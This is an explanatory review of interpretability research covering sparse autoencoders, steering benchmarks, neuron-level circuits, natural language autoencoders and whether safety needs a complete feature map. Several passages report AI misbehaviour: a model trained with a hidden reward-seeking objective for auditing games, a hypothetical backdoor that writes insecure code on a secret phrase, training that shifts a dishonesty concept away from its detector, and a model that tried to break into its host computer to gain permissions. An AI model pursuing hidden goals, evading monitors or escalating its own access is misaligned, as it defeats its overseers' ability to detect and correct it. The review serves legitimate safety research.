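The researcher detects the concept by taking the dot product of w with a new activation, and adds it by replacing an activation h with h + αw, where α sets the strength.

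In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this method and others with SAEs at two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept. The detection test included hard negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

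In the steering test, the models followed general instructions while each method pushed them towards a concept. A language model rated every response from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. These are averages over the four layers:

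| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by making a small adjustment to its weights. Wu's group introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for both detection and steering.

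Much of the SAEs' failure at detection came from poor descriptions of their latents. Using the training examples to pick the best latent for each concept raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as a classifier that counts words (0.914). But a direction that detects a concept well is often poor at producing it. Picking latents with the training examples didn't improve steering, and the linear probe steered worse than the SAEs even though it was among the best at detection.

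### Choosing latents by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used this difference to select better latents. They first multiplied each latent's dictionary direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. This gives a list of tokens that the latent should promote. They then amplified the latent while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checked whether those tokens became more likely. Their output score is the rise in

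$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where r is the rank of the highest-ranked token on the list, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary.

One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over. A latent in layer 22 has an output score of 0.81 for words about hair, although it doesn't fire on those words. Amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. The first kind of latent was common in early layers and the second kind in late layers.

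Filtering by output score brought SAEs close to LoRA on AxBench, though still far behind prompting. These are the steering scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad's set-up, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

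The filter accounts for only part of the improvement. At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement appeared without the filter, so that share must come from other differences between the two set-ups. The filter also drops every concept whose latent scores too low, so it doesn't help anyone who needs one of those concepts. The scores for LoRA and prompting, by contrast, cover all 500 concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with human-written labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to latents that fired often in posts with that tag and rarely in others, and kept up to 50 of the best pairs. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several of the sites, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA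 had in AxBench. Leaving out Arad's output score made little difference, which suggests that accurate labels produced much of the gain.

This shows that some latents steer the model towards the concept on their label. But the method starts from the best matches in the dictionary, so it doesn't show that someone who wants a particular concept will find a latent for it. Prompting still did better than steering. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering "controlled damage" to the model and see it mainly as a way for researchers to check what a latent means.

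Choosing which latents to steer with is still an open problem in 2026. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour aren't always the best for steering, and that latents pointing in similar directions to the concept's probe can work about equally well. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) finds that the spacing of dictionary directions partly predicts which latents will need a strong push. But better selection may not be enough. Lamsiyah and colleagues review a test of steering Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen language, in which difference in means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not be the only cause of the gap.

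### Known and unknown concepts

In all these tests, the researcher starts with a concept. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that this is why SAEs lost. Anyone who can name a concept can label examples of it or ask for it in a prompt, and an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation. In discovery, the researcher is trying to find the concept. For example, a researcher might ask what makes people click on a headline. The answer could be surprise, a familiar concept that nobody may have linked to clicks before.

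For such questions, an SAE provides a list of specific candidates that is short enough to test. Errors also do less harm. A latent for surprise that misses half of all surprising headlines is a bad detector, but it can still lead a researcher to the right hypothesis. The researcher can then label the headlines for surprise directly, without the SAE.

This distinction fits the negative results well, but Peng and Movva's group drew it after seeing most of them. It also predicts that SAEs should beat simpler methods at discovery, which needs to be tested as carefully as detection and steering were.

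### Generating hypotheses from text

The best support comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts with texts that each have an outcome, such as headlines and their click rates. It works in three steps:

1. Turn each text into an embedding and train an SAE on the embeddings.
2. Use a statistical model to select the latents that best predict the outcome.
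3. Have a language model describe each selected latent.

Each feature description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks". Movva and colleagues compared this method with topic models, short word sequences, and recent methods based on language models. On synthetic data with known answers, its F1 score was at least 0.06 higher than that of any alternative. On real data, they report about twice as many statistically significant findings, with 10 to 100 times less compute than the language-model methods. Human raters also found the SAE's hypotheses more helpful.

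Because the second step can use any statistical model, researchers can also control for factors they already know about. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method in this way. For instance, a study of political speeches could look for differences between parties that remain after accounting for the year.

### Comparing models by their answers

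Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a similar approach to compare models. They gave two models the same prompts and ran the responses through a third, Llama 3.3 70B, which had an SAE with 65,536 latents. They looked for latents that were active in more of one model's responses than the other's. A language model turned the largest differences into hypotheses, and another checked each hypothesis against the responses.

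One comparison was between Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-Next, a version fine-tuned to handle images. LLaVA-Next's responses were 8.6 percentage points more likely to contain stray words such as "nobody" and 5 points more likely to contain sarcasm. In another, Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models, by 20 points. On average, the SAE found larger differences than a language model that compared the responses directly, and the direct comparison cost two to eight times as much.

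The group also hid a few texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, in a collection of 1,000. The SAE method recovered the combinations, while a language model found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts. In the training data of Tulu 3, an open model, the SAE also revealed that maths prompts in a certain format taught the model to add "I hope it is correct".

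These results favour SAEs for discovery. But the group mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, as its language model, and a stronger one might now do better. The SAE is also applied to the model that reads the responses, not the one that wrote them, so it can reveal only what shows in the text and would miss any goal that the writing model successfully hides.

### Auditing models

In early 2025, Anthropic researchers including Marks ran an "auditing game" to test whether people could uncover a model's hidden objective. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. Three of them identified the objective using SAEs, behavioural tests and the model's training data. The fourth, which could only chat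 with the model, failed.

The game shows that SAEs can contribute to a successful audit, but not that the teams needed them. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning, had also worked well for finding the answer in the training data. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised. The game involved only four teams and one model, which is too small a sample to rank the methods.

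Anthropic also uses SAEs to assess its own models. According to its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), researchers usually start from transcripts of worrying model behavior and look at which latents were active. Some of these latents represent distress or an awareness of being tested. The researchers can then use them to monitor other transcripts or as starting points for attribution graphs. When assessing Claude Opus 4.6 for release, they compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents.

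The main difficulty is the number of activations. If 100 latents are active on each token, a response of 1,000 tokens has 100,000 activations to look through, many of them about grammar or particular words. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme therefore trained "turn-averaged" SAEs on the residual stream averaged over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation. The 1,000-token response would then have only 100 active latents.

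They compared the two kinds of SAE on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one conversation, the user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The most active latents in the ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic. In the turn-averaged SAE, the most active one was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the latents in two tests:

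| Test | Ordinary SAE | Turn-averaged SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a turn among ten from its latents | 95% | 74% |
| Judge prefers its description of the whole turn | 23% | 77% |

The turn-averaged SAE is better for a quick overview but loses detail. If a model lies in one short sentence, a feature that is active on only those 5 tokens out of 500 keeps 1% of its strength in the average, so the SAE could easily miss the lie. The tests also only compare one SAE with another. They don't measure whether an auditor would learn more from either SAE than from having a language model read the transcript.

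### Latents that predict mistakes

A finding can also be true without identifying a cause. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (October 2026), Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues looked for latents that explain why two small Gemma 3 models choose wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They used eight datasets and varied the prompt wording and answer order.

Some latents did predict when a model would be wrong. The group excluded those that mostly tracked the format, the topic or the letter of the correct answer. They then set each remaining latent to zero or to its average value, or raised it, and measured the change in the margin, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its highest score for a wrong one. These edits moved the margin more and corrected more mistakes than edits to random latents did. But they rarely corrected mistakes, and a latent's effect sometimes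 reversed when the group reworded the prompt or reordered the answers.

The group also adapted HalluSAE, an existing method for predicting errors, and found that 95.5% of its latents failed their check for format and topic effects. The check is very strict because, in each setting, a latent fails if it ranks in the top fifth on any of four measures. If the measures were independent, 59% of latents would fail by chance. Even so, the 95.5% failure rate suggests that HalluSAE relies heavily on the form of the questions.

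A latent that predicts a model's mistakes can be useful as a warning even if changing the latent doesn't correct them. But someone who wants to know why the model was wrong has to test the latent's effects separately. Peng and Movva's argument that errors do little harm therefore works best for claims about text, which a researcher can check just by labelling more examples.

Marks thinks that discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of the value of interpretability, and that more of it comes from cases where people know the concept but have no data that isolates it. Suppose all the professors in a set of biographies are men and all the nurses are women. A classifier trained on them may learn gender instead of profession, and the data contains no examples that would show the difference. In such a case, Marks and his colleagues had a person read descriptions of the latents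 the classifier relied on and delete the latents about gender.

Here too, a simpler method had a similar effect: deleting gendered words from the biographies. Marks takes this to mean that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still expects interpretability to help where the missing data is hard to create. He gives the example of distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes. One reader doubted that such cases would arise if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

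## Is a learned dictionary needed at all?

Researchers built SAEs because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In 2026, several groups returned to neurons with newer models and better tools, and concluded that researchers had given up on them too early. If people can understand neurons, they can avoid many of the problems with learned dictionaries, because neurons need no extra training, don't depend on an SAE's random seed and leave no reconstruction error.

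### Neurons in current models

The neurons that Bricken's group rated could only be zero or positive. Most current language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two detectors and the activation

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$$

The neuron then adds h times a fixed vector, w_down, to the residual stream. SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e^−z), which is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative, so the first detector works as a gate.

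When the gate's detector outputs 3, SiLU turns it into 2.86. The neuron's activation is then 5.7 if the other detector outputs 2, and −5.7 if it outputs −2, so the neuron adds a positive multiple of w_down in the first case and a negative multiple in the second. Researchers call these two signs the neuron's poles and describe them separately because each can respond to different text. When the gate's detector outputs −3, SiLU returns only −0.14, so the neuron adds very little whether the other detector outputs 2 or −2.

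### Circuits made of neurons

Earlier studies of circuits compared SAE latents with the coordinates of an MLP's output, which mix the neurons together and have no privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the neurons' own activations instead.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the score m is the gap between its raw scores for the two verbs. The group picked a set of neurons C as the circuit, replaced every other neuron's activation with its average, and computed

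$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m(M) is the intact model's score and m(∅) is the score with every neuron averaged. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone preserves the model's preference. The group also ran the reverse test, averaging only the neurons in the circuit, which should make the preference disappear.

To pick the circuit, they ranked neurons by how much each one contributed to the score. They took a neuron's activation v on a sentence x and on its counterpart x′ ("The parent"), and multiplied the difference by a gradient:

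$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Integrated gradients, the usual method, averages this gradient over several steps between the two activations. A newer method, RelP, needs only one gradient. It first makes the model linear by freezing the attention patterns, the normalization factors and part of each gate at their values for that text. The group used the frozen model only for ranking and tested the circuits in the original model.

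Circuits of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. Using RelP instead closed this gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on sentences outside the training set. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons. The 200 includes repeats, because a neuron was counted separately at each position in the sentence.

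The SAEs in this comparison came from Llama Scope and had only eight times as many latents as the activations had dimensions. Results were similar on two Gemma 2 models, but the benchmark covers only one kind of grammar. Transcoders would have been a stronger baseline than SAEs because they are designed for tracing circuits.

For transcoders, the group instead repeated a published case study. Lindsey and colleagues had used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. On the same question, Arora's group found 257 important neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They interpreted these using published descriptions of every neuron in that model from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The 23 neurons they picked out for their especially clear descriptions fell into the same six groups that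 Lindsey and colleagues had found, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name other state capitals. Across 50 questions of this kind, changing a single "say a capital" neuron often made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. The neurons affect the answer, but the simplified circuit leaves out more than 90% of the neurons that the method marked as important.

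The connections between neurons were less sparse than the neurons themselves. On the grammar task, the group started from the 1,000 most important neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. An explanation that involves relatively few neurons can therefore still be very long.

### Does each pole have one job?

A small circuit is useful only if people can say what its neurons do. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) roughly estimates, from preliminary audits at Goodfire, that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

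Part of the difference comes from how the essay treats neurons that respond to several things. Under superposition, a neuron's concepts should be unrelated, because features interfere less if they rarely occur together. Cammarata argues that the concepts in most apparent mixtures are related, and calls the pattern "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

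The essay also revisits Inception v1, the image classifier with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural features but the same size and data, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions represented coarser concepts, such as all cars, but not stranger mixtures. If architecture is the cause, findings from older networks may not apply to current ones. For example, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that neurons explain AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, less completely and less clearly than principal components do.

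The 90% figure depends heavily on the counting rule. Cammarata notes that it changes with the activation threshold and with what is treated as a single concept. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and readers would disagree about whether these belong to the same concept. A determined reader can find a link between almost any two topics, so a figure like this is informative only when compared with the same judgement for random directions.

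### Predicting what a neuron does

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), relies less on judgement. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. On each token, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised prediction loss by 2.9%.

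That is a small rise for a change to every layer at once. By comparison, an SAE on one MLP's output in Gemma-2-2B raised the loss by 1.6% in the experiments by Paulo and colleagues. The small rise also weakens an old objection to reading neurons, which is that descriptions based on a neuron's strongest activations are usually less accurate for its weak ones. This matters less if the model barely needs the weak activations. However, an average over ordinary text can't show whether they matter on rare inputs.

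Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped these small circuits into "modes", so that a neuron has two modes if it takes part in two different computations. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

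Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because little random text comes close to fitting the description. A harder test used the descriptions to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. After the neuron was deleted, putting the predicted values into the model repaired 73% of the damage that this method could repair at best.

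This is close to the test that Bricken and colleagues considered too expensive in 2023, in which values predicted from written descriptions replace the real activations. But the test here measures the damage for each neuron separately. If every neuron in a model ran on predicted values, the errors could build up from layer to layer, as they do when transcoders replace all the MLPs.

### Judging neurons by what they add

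Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at neurons' outputs instead of the text that activates them. Since a neuron can only add or subtract one fixed vector, two unrelated inputs might activate it because the same output is useful for both. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, but the automated description of the neuron doesn't mention John.

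The vector of a neuron in superposition would instead combine unrelated concepts, and the neuron would add all of them each time. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were spread across many neurons, so making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

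The 1% figure doesn't conflict with older reports that neurons fire on unrelated text, because it measures something else. A neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts has one effect on the output but may still be a poor detector of either context. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by the same pair, tested how well neurons detect harmful text. They generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. In steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods.

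Neurons are also more practical for studying a fine-tuned model, because researchers can compare each neuron directly with the same neuron in the original. With an SAE, they would first need to train or adapt a dictionary for the new model. Shone and Dunlap used this comparison to help an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also studied models trained to forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

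### Larger models use more neurons

All the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model. In late November, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on a token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose, as it did in all four families of ordinary, or "dense", models:

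| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. That is almost as many as the 5,376 dimensions of its residual stream, whereas a typical SAE has an L0 of 50 to 200. By this measure, neurons are much less sparse than latents, though the comparison is not quite fair because SAEs achieve their low L0 partly by leaving out information.

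The study also found that the original figure of 7.8% understated the share of active neurons the model kept. The tested Qwen model has a "shared" expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left its neurons untouched. With those neurons counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The study didn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

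These results are compatible with the claim that most poles have one job, because the study's neuron counts don't measure what each neuron means. A large model could use more single-purpose neurons on each token. The results are also compatible with the circuits of 200 neurons, which only have to account for the choice between two verbs, while the 286,000 neurons have to account for everything the model uses to predict a token. But an explanation of a whole prediction would get longer as models grow, even if each neuron were clear.

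### Which texts were examined

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on the text that researchers run through the model. People want interpretability mainly for unexpected behaviour, so a description that works on familiar documents may fail where it matters most. The post suggests testing jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, odd tokens that make models misbehave, and puzzles whose rules appear only in the prompt. It also proposes a minimum standard, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

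The post reports no experiments, but Shone and Dunlap cite earlier evidence that explanations of neurons change with the dataset, which gives the worry some support. The cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku also failed on scrambled text, so the problem isn't limited to neurons. Neurons do have one advantage over SAEs on strange inputs. Their activations are exact on any text, so only the descriptions can fail, while an SAE can also fail to reconstruct the activation.

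### What a list of neurons would complete

MLP neurons trivially satisfy the first meaning of "complete", because the activations of all the neurons in a block determine its output exactly. The list of neurons is also finite and known in advance (459,000 in Llama-3.1-8B), so we don't need to ask whether a larger dictionary would reveal more.

Describing every neuron looks affordable even for the largest models. A gated neuron has three vectors of weights, so in a model with 7,000 dimensions each neuron has 21,000 parameters. A trillion-parameter model of that width would have at most about 48 million neurons, or 96 million poles (two per neuron). At a tenth of a cent each, describing every pole would cost about $96,000, while describing a billion latents in each of 100 layers would cost $100 million. Using agents to run experiments on every neuron would cost more.

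Neuron descriptions alone don't provide understanding, though. Descriptions from Choi and colleagues have covered every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct since October 2024, and by automated measures they are about as good as a human expert's. But the description of the "John" neuron missed what the neuron adds to the output.

Coverage also remains a problem. Gemma 3 27B has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles, in the whole model, while Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 12 million live latents for a single layer. Even if every pole had exactly one meaning, many specific concepts would have no pole of their own, and the model would have to represent them with combinations of neurons.

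Working out how neurons combine is a far larger task than describing each neuron. Llama-3.1-8B has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers. Most of these pairs probably don't matter, but researchers would still have to work out which ones do, and on which inputs.

Neurons cover only the MLPs. Attention layers also write to the residual stream, and neither their outputs nor the stream itself has a privileged basis. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably use something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in their neurons. In Llama, 459,000 neurons share a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Superposition in both places would also cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use up more than the superposition saved.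 As further evidence, Linsefors cites a Goodfire method for breaking MLP weights into components, which finds fewer active components than neurons.

If this is right, a complete map could use neurons to describe what the MLPs compute but might still need a learned dictionary to describe what attention layers read and move between tokens.

### Describing activations in prose

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do without a dictionary altogether. An NLA turns an activation into a paragraph of text and then tries to rebuild the activation from the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made both parts from copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads z and returns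 an activation. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. At first it wrote nonsense, so the group started by training both parts on summaries of the text that had produced each activation. This explained 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80%.

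The loss doesn't require the words to keep their normal meaning, so the two parts could have developed a private code. To check, the group paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that the words' ordinary meaning carries most of the information.

False statements are a bigger problem. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Descriptions were more often right about themes than about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about the text, which readers can compare with the passage.

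Editing a description gives a partial check. Before Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet, an NLA indicated that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The group changed the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line on "mouse" or "house".

Anthropic's summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on the model from the company's earlier auditing game, which has a hidden objective. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor found the objective in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The NLA clearly improved the results, but the auditor still failed most of the time.

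An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token response would take hundreds of thousands of tokens. It also doesn't produce a list of features. An NLA can suggest what one activation contains, but it can't show that a model doesn't represent some concept, which is the purpose a complete map would serve.

Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, offers an alternative that is easier to check. Feng trained a language model to write passages that strongly activate a given direction in another model, and anyone can test a passage by running it through that other model. For Qwen3.6-27B, the passages matched held-out activations better than an NLA or a search through existing text did, and they activated 89% of a held-out set of SAE latents. A reader still has to work out what the passages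 have in common.

### Training models with sparse weights

All these methods try to explain a model after it has been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models to be easier to explain. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so researchers had just a few connections to trace for each neuron.

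The group then removed every part of the model that a given task didn't need. One task was to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the remaining circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. A person can follow the whole computation, including the attention step that transcoder graphs leave out. Across the group's tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar prediction loss.

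However, the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and the group had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. To explain existing models, the group also trained "bridges" that translate between a dense model's activations and a sparse model's, but these results are preliminary. Without working bridges, the method can explain only small models built for the purpose, not the large ones that people use.

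## Does AI safety need a complete map?

Developers can test a model on only a tiny fraction of the prompts it will meet. If it behaves well in a million test conversations, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about three per million conversations of the same kind. A billion such conversations could still include up to 3,000 failures, and the tests don't cover prompts of other kinds at all. Let h(x) be 1 if the model deliberately does harm on input x and 0 if it doesn't. Testing supports a claim about the average over some collection of inputs D, but a guarantee has to cover every input:

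$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[h(x)] \le \epsilon \qquad \text{versus} \qquad h(x) = 0 \text{ for all } x$$

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, suggested that a complete set of features might make a guarantee possible. Nobody can check every input, but a model handles all of them with the same features, so researchers could check the features instead. If they have listed and understood every feature, and none supports a dangerous behaviour, then the model lacks that behaviour. This argument is known as enumerative safety. Olah called it a "vague, highly speculative idea", and it depends on four premises:

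1. The list contains every feature the model uses.
2. Each description stays correct on inputs that nobody has tried.
3. A dangerous behaviour needs a dangerous feature, and can't come from harmless features in combination.
4. People or AI systems can check the whole list.

### Completeness and labels

Current dictionaries are far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet's was missing some London boroughs. Developers will probably notice dangerous behaviours that are common, so the ones they still need to find are mostly rare. SAEs learn rare features last, so the features needed to find these behaviours are among the most likely to be missing. For example, a model might write insecure code whenever a secret phrase appears in its prompt. If the phrase never occurs in the SAE's training text, training won't push the SAE to learn a latent for it, and its reconstruction scores will be just as good without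 one.

In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that the value of mechanistic interpretability for safety would depend on superposition. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, superposition is a smaller obstacle than Olah feared, at least in the MLPs. Researchers can list every neuron there, but they still have to describe each one correctly.

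Enumerative safety was meant to avoid relying on claims about average behavior, but describing features brings those claims back. A label that predicts when a latent fires on a million passages supports a claim about its average behavior on passages of that kind. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in a 2026 overview on Astral Codex Ten that features often turned out much vaguer than they first seemed. For example, a feature labelled "God" might fire on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether results from open models apply to the companies' own unpublished architectures.

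A claim that covers every input would have to come from the weights, which are the same for all inputs. Olah notes that if a circuit is small enough, questions about its behaviour become matters of mathematical reasoning. The circuit that closes Python strings in OpenAI's weight-sparse model is about small enough for this. Nobody has a comparable circuit for a concept like deception in a frontier model.

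Labels can also go out of date. Alexander describes how this could happen if developers penalised a model during training for using a certain direction, such as one for dishonesty. If the concept helps the model earn reward, training can move it to another direction. The old detector would then miss the concept even though the model still uses it, so developers who train against a map would have to map the model again afterwards.

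### Can danger come from harmless parts?

A model needs a concept of deception to summarise a detective novel or warn someone about a scam, so finding a "deception" feature doesn't show that the model deceives anyone. Elhage and colleagues made this point in 2022 and suggested aiming instead for claims about circuits, such as the claim that deception features play no part in certain computations. To support such a claim, a map would also need to include the connections between features, which are much harder to list than the features themselves.

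Deleting features with alarming labels isn't a safe shortcut either. Alexander recounts a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which sometimes tried to break into the computer it was running on to gain more permissions. SAE features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these attempts, but when researchers suppressed these features, the model became more aggressive. It had apparently been using them to recognise that an action was too risky to take.

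A dangerous tendency may also have no corresponding feature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an example from chess in *Brainstorms* (1978). A programmer said a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This accurately and usefully described how the program played, but no part of the program stated that rule. The habit came from many other rules working together.

A language model could have habits of this kind too. Imagine an assistant with features for "this text contains a password", "I am writing an email" and "the recipient works elsewhere". Each feature is harmless on its own, and the assistant needs all three to protect passwords. Whether it leaks them depends on what it does when all three features are active. Ruling out such cases by checking combinations would mean examining about 500 billion pairs and about 170 million billion triples for a list of a million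 features.

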